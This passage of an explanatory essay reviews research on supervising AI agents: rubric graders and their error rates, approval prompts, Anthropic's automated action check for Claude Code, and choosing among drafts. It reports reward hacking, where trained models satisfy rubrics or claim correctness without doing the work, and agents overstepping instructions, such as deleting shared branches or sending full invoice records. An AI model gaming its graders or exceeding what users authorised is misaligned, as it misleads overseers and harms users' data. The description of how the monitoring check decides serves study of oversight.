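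The 100 product descriptions on which EvalGen caught 73% of the bad outputs and wrongly rejected 39% of the good ones make a convenient example. Two of the researchers had judged 49 of them bad and 51 good, so the rates correspond to these counts:

| | Failed by EvalGen's checks | Passed by EvalGen's checks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, according to people | 36 | 13 | 49 |
| Good, according to people | 20 | 31 | 51 |
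| Total | 56 | 44 | 100 |

Alignment is 2 × 0.73 × 0.61 ÷ (0.73 + 0.61), or about 66%. Someone who reads only the descriptions that pass will instead want to know how many of those are bad, which is 13 of 44, or 30%.

That share depends on how many of the descriptions were bad. If only 10 of the 100 had been bad, the same checks would have passed 58, about three of them bad. But they would also have failed about 42, 35 of them good, and a person who keeps finding nothing wrong with rejected work will probably stop looking at it. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes an automated evaluator for educational AI whose main problem in use was the number of false alarms.

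If an output has to pass every criterion, a longer rubric can catch more bad outputs but is also more likely to reject good ones. If a grader wrongly fails 3% of good outputs on each of 12 criteria, and these mistakes are independent, it will reject about 31% of good outputs.

The alignment score treats both kinds of error as equally serious, though they often aren't. Shankar and colleagues also tested EvalGen on 84 summaries of conversations between doctors and patients, which were not supposed to contain personal details. With false failures held to about 10%, the checks caught only 9 of the 27 bad summaries. A clinic would probably accept many more false failures to avoid releasing a patient's name, while a buyer who can easily correct a report might prefer fewer.

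### How far graders agree with experts

Shi and colleagues calibrated their grader against human scores in unusual detail. Two experienced developers independently scored 56 pieces of work from 0 to 2 on 11 qualities, such as whether the code ran and how easy it was to read. They compared their reasons, revised the rubric and scored again until they agreed well. A third developer then read both sets of scores, inspected the work and set the final reference scores.

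When the grader used the same rubric, its scores didn't match the reference scores well enough. The researchers kept the qualities, weights and reference scores fixed and rewrote only the grader's instructions over several rounds. They added details that the developers could fill in from experience: what evidence to look for, how serious a fault must be to lower a score, and where one quality ends and another begins.

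After calibration, the grader agreed with the reference 93.0% of the time on whether a quality was at least partly usable, compared with 92.9% for the two developers. It did much worse on the exact scores, where its weighted average for Cohen's kappa was 0.173, against 0.542 for the developers. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement on usability can be high when nearly everything is usable. For example, two graders who each passed 95% of outputs at random would agree about 90% of the time.

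The comparison is a little unfair to the grader, because the third developer had seen the other two developers' scores before setting the reference. Without the reference, those two developers had a kappa of 0.341 with each other, while the grader's kappa with them averaged 0.144. But these figures come from the work used for calibration, so the grader might do worse on new work. It could reasonably sort usable work from unusable, but its finer scores deserve little trust.

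Other studies from 2026 mostly find that graders are too lenient. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four models judged 50 medical answers that clinicians had also judged. GPT-5.5 accepted 16 that the clinicians considered inappropriate and rejected one that they considered appropriate. For Grok, the most balanced of the four, the figures were 10 and 4. Combining several graders didn't make the verdicts more valid, because the graders tended to make the same kind of mistake.

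A grader can also be too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a grader with people on answers to legal questions, where both had the official answer to check against. People marked 28% of the answers incorrect, and the grader failed 97% of these (its coverage). It also failed 15% of the answers people marked correct (its false failure rate), sometimes because an answer was accurate but not specific enough. Its alignment score would be about 91%, so having a correct answer to compare with seems to help a great deal.

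A grader's accuracy also depends on the type of criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch found that a grader matched reference labels 87% of the time on whether a chatbot's answer was factually accurate, but only 38–58% of the time on graded qualities such as helpfulness, though it was usually within one level. It flagged only 14% of the answers that were too long. *BenGER* (2026), a study of German legal reasoning, also found the highest agreement on structured criteria and the lowest on presentation. Its main grader passed a test of whether it could stand in for an expert when people had written the answers but failed when language models had, which is more worrying for anyone using a grade-and-revise loop.

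Experts disagree as well, so the buyer shouldn't expect any grader to match all of them. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three Thai bar examiners gave the same exam answer 1, 7 and 8 points, while three models gave it between 5.5 and 6. All six found that the answer reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. The marking rules didn't cover that omission, so somebody had to decide how much the citation mattered before a better grader could help.

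### Satisfying the rubric without satisfying the person

The most serious problem with the loop is that an agent can learn to satisfy the rubric without doing what the person wanted. The best evidence comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its answers and making high-scoring ones more likely. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions, using a grader's rubric scores as the reward. Three stronger models then checked the grader's verdicts.

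With a weak grader, the scores kept rising while the quality, as judged by stronger models, levelled off. Early in the medical training, all three of these stronger models rejected 39% of the criteria the grader had newly credited. By the end, they rejected 65%. With a stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The stronger models can be wrong too, but an outside medical benchmark showed the same pattern.

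The graders made three kinds of mistake in roughly equal numbers, and all three could happen with the buyer's rubric. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion. The buyer requires that "totals include freight and pallet charges", so a report that includes freight but not pallet charges might pass. Splitting this into two criteria would be safer. The graders also gave credit for things an answer only implied, and for material on the right topic that didn't make the required point. For example, a grader might accept a brochure about "flexible capacity at busy times" as confirmation that a supplier can double deliveries in December.

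Even a perfect grader can't make up for a missing criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues found that strong models preferred the trained model's answers when judging with the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers without it. Training had made the answers more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate, concise and relevant. Similarly, the buyer could receive a report that meets every criterion but recommends a quotation that expires before the order can go out.

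An agent that revises a report three times is under much less pressure than a model in training, so these percentages don't predict how often a revision loop at work will go wrong. But a model needs little practice to take some shortcuts. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that a grader could give high scores to answers that merely claimed to be correct or to meet the rubric. The researchers regraded such answers with instructions to ignore these claims and quote supporting text for each content criterion, much as Nowicki and Bhat advise.

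### Hidden criteria, fresh samples and tests

One response is to keep the agent from aiming at a fixed list. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this in training by leaving out a random part of the rubric at each step. The buyer could hold back two criteria and apply them only to the final report. The grader can't use them on earlier drafts, because its explanations would reveal them to the agent as soon as a draft failed them. Hiding criteria doesn't help with a requirement nobody thought of, and *RubricArmor* (2026) points out that dropping criteria leaves the rubric's own defects in place. Software can check a rubric for duplicated or missing entries, but this doesn't establish that the content is correct or complete, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) acknowledges of its own checks.

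Another safeguard is for a person to keep grading new outputs, which can reveal that the grader is too lenient or that a criterion is missing. The sample has to include outputs that passed, because those that failed can reveal false alarms but not the bad work the checks missed. When Shankar and colleagues let nine practitioners inspect EvalGen's results, only one went through the outputs one by one to see whether the checks had caught the bad ones. The other eight mainly looked at outputs that had failed.

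Small samples also miss rare faults. If 14% of passed reports were bad, a random sample of 20 would still contain no bad ones about one time in 20. Who checks the sample matters too. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), two models agreed with experts on the coherence, consistency and relevance of summaries more closely than paid crowd workers did. A check by whoever is available could therefore be less reliable than the model's own grading.

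For some criteria, the buyer can replace the grader with a program that adds up the prices or confirms that a file opens. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends such tests because they are fast, cheap and repeatable, but notes that they can reject valid work that takes an unexpected form. Claude Opus 4.5 failed one flight-booking test as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result.

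A program also applies only one reading of a criterion. Two people who tried EvalGen wanted no hashtags in the output, and both received code that checked for the # symbol. This worked for one, who only wanted the symbol removed. The other wanted the word removed too, and the code couldn't detect a "Nike" left over from "#Nike". Tests can also pass on parts of a product that nobody can use. In one task that Shi and colleagues describe, an agent wrote the inner workings of a workflow-management program but left a placeholder instead of the user's screens. The grader caught this because it had evidence from running the program as well as from its code.

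### What the user still decides

When a second model does the grading, the user still has to choose the criteria, say which are essential and define words like "reasonable". The user also has to decide whether a missed fault or a false alarm would be worse, and adjust the grader accordingly. A new model or a revised rubric can change how the grader behaves, so someone has to decide when to test it again.

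An Anthropic engineer found that a separate grader helped when a task was near the limit of what the model could do, but added needless cost when the model already did the task reliably. In an early comparison, the full system, which also included a planning agent, cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent, but only the full system produced a working game.

The user also chooses which draft to keep. The engineer regularly preferred a design from the middle of a run to the last one, even though scores generally improved. The rubric's wording also shaped the designs in ways the engineer hadn't expected; for example, the phrase "museum quality" made them look more alike.

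When a loop stops because it has reached its limit, the work still fails the rubric. If the buyer's report lacks only the December confirmation, the agent may have searched badly, or the supplier may never have put anything in writing. More rounds could help if the search was bad, but if nothing is in writing, the buyer needs to phone the supplier.

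## Approving plans and approving single actions

A rubric is useful only once there is a draft to grade. Before that, an agent may show the buyer a plan for the comparison, or stop partway to ask for permission to sign in to a supplier's portal. People reject plans far more often than single actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of its permission prompts.

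These figures don't prove that people read plans and ignore prompts. A plan proposes how to do a job, and sensible people can disagree with it. Most permission prompts are probably for routine steps such as running a test, so a user who read every word would still approve nearly all of them. To find out whether people read the prompts, somebody has to plant one that should be rejected, which Anthropic has also done.

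### What each request shows

In plan approval, the agent shows the user its plan and waits for them to accept, edit or reject it. The buyer's agent might propose to read the three quotations, multiply the prices by last year's order volumes and rank the totals. The buyer can accept this, change "last year's" to "next year's", or reject it and explain that delivery in December matters more than price. They can judge the plan because it describes the job in their own terms, and changing it is easy because the agent hasn't done anything yet.

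Plans also help with the problems that people most often step in to fix. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Developers most often intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they requested (51%). Only 34% intervened because the agent was about to run a risky command. A plan can reveal the first two problems before any work starts. It helps less with the third, because an agent can depart from a plan after the user has accepted it.

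A permission prompt covers one action, such as running a command or opening a file. The user can typically allow it once, allow it from now on, or refuse. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, describe a case in which a user asked Codex to replace one word in one file. The prompt showed a line of code that checked whether the file existed, changed the word and searched for the result. One option was to allow it and not be asked again about "sed -i", a command that edits files in place. A user who doesn't know the command can't tell what they are approving, and one who picks that option to save time may also be allowing edits to other files. A short command can be just as uninformative, because it may run a script whose contents the prompt doesn't show.

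As of April 2026, 15 of 21 commercial and open-source agent systems included approval of single actions, according to Wang, Li and Tian's *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Products differ in how much choice they give the user. For *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action that its permission settings covered, and they found no way to approve anything in advance. In its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, they couldn't set permissions for the browser. They concluded that users often have to choose between frequent interruptions and automatic review that they can't inspect or control.

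Many people avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any code in a general-purpose language such as Python, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. The 3% rejection rate therefore covers only the prompts people still see.

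### One dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous could run even if the tester approved.

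The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, an automated check that reviews an agent's actions in place of the user, and it blocked 937, or 89.0%. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that it had allowed. The remaining numbers follow from these:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
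| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the check or the tester could stop a command, they would have stopped 943 between them, raising the share stopped from 89.0% with the check alone to 89.6%. A second reviewer is most useful when they catch what the first one misses, but the testers caught only 5% of the commands that the check allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

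The testers' block rate for dangerous commands also fell as the session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but people who reach 50 prompts may also be people who approve quickly.

The testers had less reason to be careful than someone working on their own files. A buyer whose only copy of the quotations is in a folder would probably read a command to delete that folder more carefully. But the testers were professionals who knew that someone was evaluating them, and the commands were clearly dangerous, both of which should have made detection easier. Anthropic also ran the study on its own product and published it to explain why it was making auto mode the default. I would therefore be wary of treating 13.6% as the rate for people in general, but the gap is so wide that the check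 would probably still do better under conditions much more favorable to the testers.

The experiment's scoring also has no penalty for blocking harmless actions, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that on 10,000 real actions from the company's own staff, the check blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. At that rate, a run of 100 harmless actions has about a one-in-three chance of at least one needless block. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the check missed 17%, compared with 11% in the experiment.

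Anthropic's evidence from ordinary use is weaker. The company had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, rating how harmful each was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and the safety systems may have flagged different kinds of sessions in each. The model's grades can also be wrong.

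### How the automated check decides

Most actions never reach the check. Claude Code lets the agent read and search files without asking, and in auto mode the agent can also edit files inside the project folder, where developers can usually review and reverse the changes. The check covers the rest, including shell commands, web requests and anything outside the folder. Its input includes the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't influence the decision with a persuasive justification.

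A fast first stage answers only yes or no and errs towards blocking. On its own, it would block 8.5% of harmless actions. A second stage reasons about the actions the first one flagged, which lowers that rate to 0.4% but lets through a few dangerous actions that the first stage would have blocked. When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to take over.

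The check has to determine whether the user authorised an action, which is harder than determining whether it is dangerous. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of some code. The agent finds matching branches on the shared server and tries to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The check is supposed to block this because the request was vague and the deletion permanent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as permission for it.

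People disagree about who should approve actions. Wang and colleagues argue that human participation is indispensable because only the user knows what they meant, and a request is rarely precise enough for a model to work it out. The misses support their argument. But knowing what you meant doesn't help if you approve the prompt without reading it, and in the experiment most people missed commands that were dangerous whatever the user had meant. It would be sensible for the check to look for danger and ask the user only when the answer depends on what they intended. Anthropic describes auto mode as arguably a step backwards for people who do review every action, and still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

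Auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans since August 14, 2026. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other apps, so more people who have never programmed will rely on it.

### Would fewer prompts help?

If fatigue is the problem, a filter that removes routine prompts ought to help. Suppose the buyer's agent makes 100 requests, and the last would delete the folder of quotations. If the buyer sees them all and is as attentive as the testers, they have about a 5% chance of stopping the deletion. Now suppose a filter approves most requests automatically and shows only ten, and that it keeps the dangerous one nine times in ten. If the buyer is as alert as the testers were early in a session, the chance becomes

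0.9 × 0.17 ≈ 0.15

This is three times better, even though the filter sometimes lets the deletion through without showing it to the buyer. A filter only has to show the buyer the dangerous request about 30% of the time to beat showing everything. But with this filter, the deletion still goes ahead 85% of the time. If it blocked the ten requests instead of showing them to the buyer, it would stop the deletion 90% of the time. It would also block at least nine harmless requests, so the agent would have to do those things another way or leave them until the buyer had time to look properly.

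The calculation depends on a shorter list making people more alert, and one experiment gives some reason to doubt that it does. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email and travel. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions and left the other ten for people to decide, including all seven that went beyond the tasks.

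The second group's filter kept every action worth refusing, but that group blocked 53.9% of those actions, compared with 59.6% for the group that saw everything. Removing the routine prompts didn't by itself make people better at judging the rest. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so a filter could still help over a longer day.

### Rules written in advance

Yan's third group wrote rules before the day began. For each of four categories (spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information), they chose whether the assistant could always act, should ask, or must never act. This group blocked only about 40% of the actions that went too far, even though nothing was waiting for an answer when they made their choices. After adjustment, this was 20.1 percentage points below the group asked to approve every action (95% confidence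 interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap with the filtered group was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, leaving those decisions for later, and chose "never" for 16 and "always" for 10. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, the rules allowed 15 automatically, and participants approved the other 133 when the assistant asked.

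They also approved such actions more readily than the other groups did, accepting 66.8% of the prompts they saw, compared with 40.3% for people who saw every action. This is partly a selection effect, because anyone who had ruled out a category never saw its prompts, which left more permissive people to answer them. Selection can't explain all of it, because the group also blocked fewer excessive actions overall, even counting those that its "never" rules stopped. Writing a rule may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but the study can't show this. Participants in all three groups said they felt in control.

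The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to an average of 10.9, but they didn't reliably save time because participants had to write them first. Over weeks of use, a rule could save more time than it took to write. Yan added participants to this group after the random assignment had ended, but the result was similar without them. A bigger limitation is that nobody's money or messages were at stake.

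The categories may have been too broad. A rule against all spending would also have stopped the airport ride that the task required, so "ask" was a reasonable choice there. For private information, 23 of 35 participants chose "ask", which was harder to justify because "never" would have blocked every excessive action and no necessary one, although participants couldn't have known that. The buyer could write narrower rules: the agent may read anything in the quotations folder, may never place an order, and must ask before writing to a supplier it hasn't contacted before. Of these three actions, the buyer would then have to review only messages to new suppliers, where the right decision depends on the circumstances.

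### What a yes or a no means

Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approval as a stable preference. A tool that did so could spare users the work of writing rules, for example by no longer asking to open a supplier's website after the buyer has approved 20 such requests. But it would also remove prompts when people had approved requests out of fatigue rather than trust. In the study's interviews, people described clicking through familiar prompts because they were tired or in a hurry. One had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Of the 107 people who answered the survey's questions on permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% approved requests by default.

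Even a careful approval may apply only to the situation in which the user gave it. In the same survey, 82.2% of respondents were more willing to grant a permission in an isolated environment, and 67.3% were less willing when the request didn't fit the task. The buyer might let an agent open the folder of last year's contracts to compare prices, but not to answer a supplier who asks what a competitor charges.

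Yan's participants were inconsistent in a similar way. Before the simulated day, they had said what the assistant should do in several examples. In 56 cases, a participant had said that the assistant should never take a particular excessive action but later wrote a rule that made it ask. In 24 of these cases, the participant approved the action when the prompt appeared. Some may have changed their minds once they saw the circumstances, and others may have clicked without thinking, but we can't tell which from a record of approvals.

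Refusals are ambiguous too. The practitioner who turned down several of Codex's requests saw it continue another way. An agent may reasonably try another command after one is refused, and this is often what the user wants. But a user who refuses to let an agent open a file of passwords may mean to protect only that file, or to forbid anything that requires a password. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let people say which they mean.

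If the buyer refuses to let the agent sign in to a supplier's portal, for example, they may only want to protect their account, in which case the agent could look for the prices in old emails. But they may want to keep the supplier's confidential prices out of the report, which would rule out the emails too. A plain "deny" button doesn't distinguish between these reasons. Until tools offer a better choice, the buyer can add a sentence to the refusal, or reject the plan, where there is more room to explain.

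Developers who review an agent's code carefully aren't necessarily careful with its approval prompts. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of other developers. That difference is too small to be statistically reliable. These figures don't measure mistakes, since approving a harmless action without much thought can be reasonable. But 21% often approved requests to read passwords or other sensitive files without looking closely. People who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review, possibly because heavy users both hear about more problems and see more prompts. Developers can return to code after the agent has written it, whereas a prompt interrupts other work and leaves the agent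 idle until someone answers.

### Checking partway through

An agent can also pause to ask whether its work so far is right, rather than whether it may take the next action. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) timed these pauses with the aim of saving time. They first watched eight people use agents. The participants commonly looked at the final result, went back through the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything from there.

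Suppose the user has confirmed the work up to step *i* and will next check it after step *j*. The expected time to finish is

T(i, j) = c + P × R(j) + the sum over each step *m* from i + 1 to j of pₘ × (dₘ + rₘ + R(m − 1))

Here *c* is the time a check takes, *P* is the chance that every step since the last check is right, and *R(k)* is the shortest expected time to finish once the user has confirmed step *k*. The sum covers the cases where a step was wrong. In it, *pₘ* is the chance that the first error was at step *m*, *dₘ* is the time to find and correct that error, and *rₘ* is the time to redo the work from *m* to *j*. A program works backwards from the last step to find the checks that give the lowest total expected time.

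One of their tasks was an eight-step shopping job in which each step took 20 seconds and had an 87.5% chance of being right. The agent would complete all eight steps correctly only about a third of the time. If it made a mistake at step 2 and the user checked only at the end, the agent would have to redo seven steps, taking 140 seconds. If the user checked after step 4, it would have to redo three, taking 60 seconds. But if the mistake came at step 8, it would redo only that step either way, and the earlier check would have been wasted.

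Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise simulated agents that were shopping, editing images or playing a cooking game. Tasks took 13.54% less time on average with checks placed by the model than with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the model-placed checks. These checks cut task time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it came late.

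Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, so participants had good reason to check. The model also assumes that anyone who checks a faulty step will recognise the fault, but Anthropic's testers mostly didn't. The accuracy figures came from 2025 agents. If each step were right 99% of the time, the eight-step job would succeed 92% of the time and a check halfway would rarely be worth making, though a job of 100 such steps would still fail more often than not. The model includes only time, so irreversible payments and deletions get no extra weight. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding mandatory checks for high-stakes actions later.

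Their result does support reviewing plans. A wrong assumption in the plan is the earliest error an agent can make, and all the work that follows may need redoing. A buyer who changes "last year's volumes" to "next year's" before the agent starts saves more effort than one who notices the mistake in the finished table.

### Showing what an action would do

Sometimes even a careful reading of an approval prompt won't reveal a problem. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies full invoice records into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user could object only if they knew what the agent had put in the file several steps earlier.

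They tested four versions of the prompt on 80 volunteers, with 20 assigned to each. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's original instruction.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
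| The original instruction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last version showed the user's own words at the top and explained, just above the buttons, that the attachment came from full invoice records and would go to the auditor. It linked this explanation to the steps that supported it and left the user to decide whether the attachment broke the instruction.

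Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising that information added 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the 95% interval ran from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 19.7, so the added gain may not be real. Organising didn't help when the problem depended on a chain of several earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests whether they saw the log or the organised version. All four groups did far better than Anthropic's testers, probably because half of the requests were bad and the participants had nothing else to do.

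Better prompts take longer to read. At 33 seconds each, 100 of them would take the buyer 55 minutes, so this design only makes sense for a few important actions. It also needs software that can trace where a file's contents came from. In a separate test, the researchers' system detected 89.2% of violations, and a user would get no useful warning about the rest.

A prompt should show whether the user can undo the action. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners already think about this. One interviewee relied on backups to recover from mistakes, but still preferred to delete files personally. They suggest that prompts show whether an action is reversible and how to reverse it, with stronger warnings for irreversible actions. Nobody in their study tried such a prompt, and users could become as used to the stronger warning as they were to the old one if it appeared too often.

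When changes are reversible, an agent may not need to ask before making them. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that lets an agent edit, rename and delete files without prompting the user, but leaves the originals unchanged until the user has reviewed and accepted the result. The user can then review the actual changes together instead of guessing what each command might do. The system can't undo the agent having read a password, so it still asks before the agent opens sensitive files.

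The buyer can apply the same idea without special software by giving the agent a copy of the quotations folder to reorganise freely. An email to a supplier can't be recalled, so the agent should leave it as a draft, and the buyer should read the text and the recipient's name before sending it.

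## Choosing between alternatives

An agent that leaves one draft email could just as easily leave four. Choosing is often easier than specifying, because the buyer may recognise a good email without being able to describe one in advance. An agent can also offer choices before it writes anything, such as whether to press for a lower price or earlier delivery. The buyer can answer in seconds, but must do so without seeing the result. Four finished emails take longer to read, but they show details nobody would have thought to ask about.

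### Questions before the work

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for people who want a website but can't specify one as a professional would. The user starts by describing what they want in a sentence or two, such as a platform for sharing recipes. The system turns this into a requirements document, which tells a coding agent what the finished site must do.

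A language model first splits the job into a tree with five main branches: the product overview, the core functions, general qualities such as speed and security, the business rules and the user's experience of the site. Each branch divides into smaller topics. The system takes these one at a time and asks the user to pick or rank a few options. Users can answer "don't care", which makes the system skip the topic or approach it differently, or "don't know" to get an explanation if they don't understand the question. They also rate their confidence in each decision from 0 to 1, and the system gives more guidance when the rating is low.

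After each topic, the model summarises the answers and adds, changes or removes topics in the rest of the tree. In one example, the user wanted a Spanish-language news site for readers in Peru and elsewhere in Latin America. They ranked its main audiences as professionals, then general readers, then young people interested in public issues, with a confidence of 0.8. They then chose data-driven journalism over investigations, expert commentary and comparisons between countries, with a confidence of 0.9. The system then dropped a set of questions about the news market. When no topics remain, a model writes the document from the user's answers.

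The buyer could use a much smaller tree. Asking "If no supplier offers both, which matters more, the lowest total cost or confirmed capacity in December?" would have brought out the December requirement before the agent opened any quotations. The buyer might answer "don't care" about the colour of the boxes and "don't know" about the grade of cardboard.

Zhou and colleagues tested the system on 37 cases. They had models write requirements documents for real websites and treated each document as a user's hidden requirements. DeepSeek-R1, a language model, played a non-expert user who knew the document but opened with only a short request. Another model then scored the share of the hidden requirements that the system's finished document met.

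| Model writing the document | Coding agent, no questions | Free conversation | Tree of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The researchers' headline figure is the tree's 54% improvement over free conversation on Gemini. Compared with asking no questions, the tree improved results by 19% on Gemini and by under 4% on Claude. With two of the three models, free conversation did worse than asking no questions, so how an agent asks seems to matter. Part of the benefit came from asking people to pick or rank, which by itself raised GPT-5's score on core functions by 4.7%. Letting earlier answers reshape the tree helped more. The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.5 build websites from the documents, and a model judged that the share of requirements met rose from 0.338 without questions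 to 0.656 with the tree.

The simulated user gave the same answer as people in 67.7% of cases, slightly less often than people agreed with each other (72.2%). But the simulated user had a complete description of what it wanted, whereas real users often work out their standards by looking at results. The study's only real user, a non-expert who worked through ten cases, also got better documents as they answered more questions.

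One of those cases, a tool for monitoring how fast a website loads, shows that multiple-choice questions can leave out something the user needs. In the exchange that Zhou and colleagues reproduce, the user accepted the recommended option for two of three questions, which left those decisions to the model. The finished document didn't include a command-line version of the tool or a way for other programs to connect to it. Both were among the hidden requirements, but neither had appeared among the options. A confidence score can't reveal a missing option. The researchers also warn that the system can amplify an early misunderstanding, because each answer shapes later questions. The buyer can guard against both problems by asking what the questions left out and by rereading the summary before the agent starts.

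### How much picking the best version gains

Suppose the agent has instead written four complete supplier comparisons and the buyer picks the one that looks best. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), a study of product ideas, lists three things that determine how good the best idea in a set is: how many ideas there are, how good they are on average and how much they vary. The buyer also has to recognise the best comparison.

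If the quality of the versions is normally distributed and the versions are independent, the expected gain over taking one at random is

gain = r × m(n) × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, and *r* is the correlation between the reviewer's judgement and true quality, from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect judgement. *m(n)* is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A table from the University of Washington gives it as 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four and 1.42 for eight.

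Jiang, Lu and Gao (2026), in *Sampling headroom is not selection gain*, prove this by splitting true quality into a part that the judgement tracks and a part that it misses:

quality = r × judgement + √(1 − r²) × noise

The version with the highest judgement scores *m(n)* on judgement, on average. The reviewer can't see the noise, so choosing does nothing to it and it still averages zero. That leaves *r* times *m(n)*. In standard deviations, the gains are:

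| Versions | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.282 | 0.508 | 0.564 |
| 4 | 0.515 | 0.926 | 1.029 |
| 8 | 0.712 | 1.281 | 1.424 |

A buyer who reads four versions with *r* at 0.5 gains about half a standard deviation. Raising *r* to 0.9, perhaps by checking each version's prices against the quotations, adds about 0.41. Asking for eight versions instead adds about 0.20 and doubles the reading. At *r* = 0.5, the buyer would need 20 versions to gain as much as from four at *r* = 0.9. If the extra reading is so tiring that *r* falls below 0.36, the buyer gains less from eight versions than from four at *r* = 0.5.

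Jiang and colleagues tested the idea on AI-generated videos of physical events, using automated scoring methods instead of people. Generating 16 videos per scene instead of 4 raised the quality of the best one by 9.23 points, on a benchmark where a single video averaged between 25 and 41. But none of the three scoring methods reliably picked the better videos. The correlation between a method's scores and true quality explained about 63% of the variation in how much of the possible gain the method recovered.

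The correlation between a judge's scores and reference ratings has to be measured among versions of the same work. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The scores correlated with the reference ratings at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall correlation came from recognising prompts whose answers were all good or all poor, which doesn't help anyone choose between them. GPT-5's choices recovered only 21% of the gain that perfect choices would have brought.

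GPT-5 had also given both answers the same score in about two-thirds of the pairs. When Landesberg asked it to compare two answers directly, it recovered 61.2% of the possible gain, compared with 21.1% when it scored the same answers separately. The pairs included 500 easy ones, and direct comparison didn't always help in stricter tests with four answers. People may differ from GPT-5, but a buyer who has given three reports 7 out of 10 can't use those scores to choose between them either. They could read two side by side, decide which they would rather act on, and then compare that one with the third.

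### When the versions resemble each other

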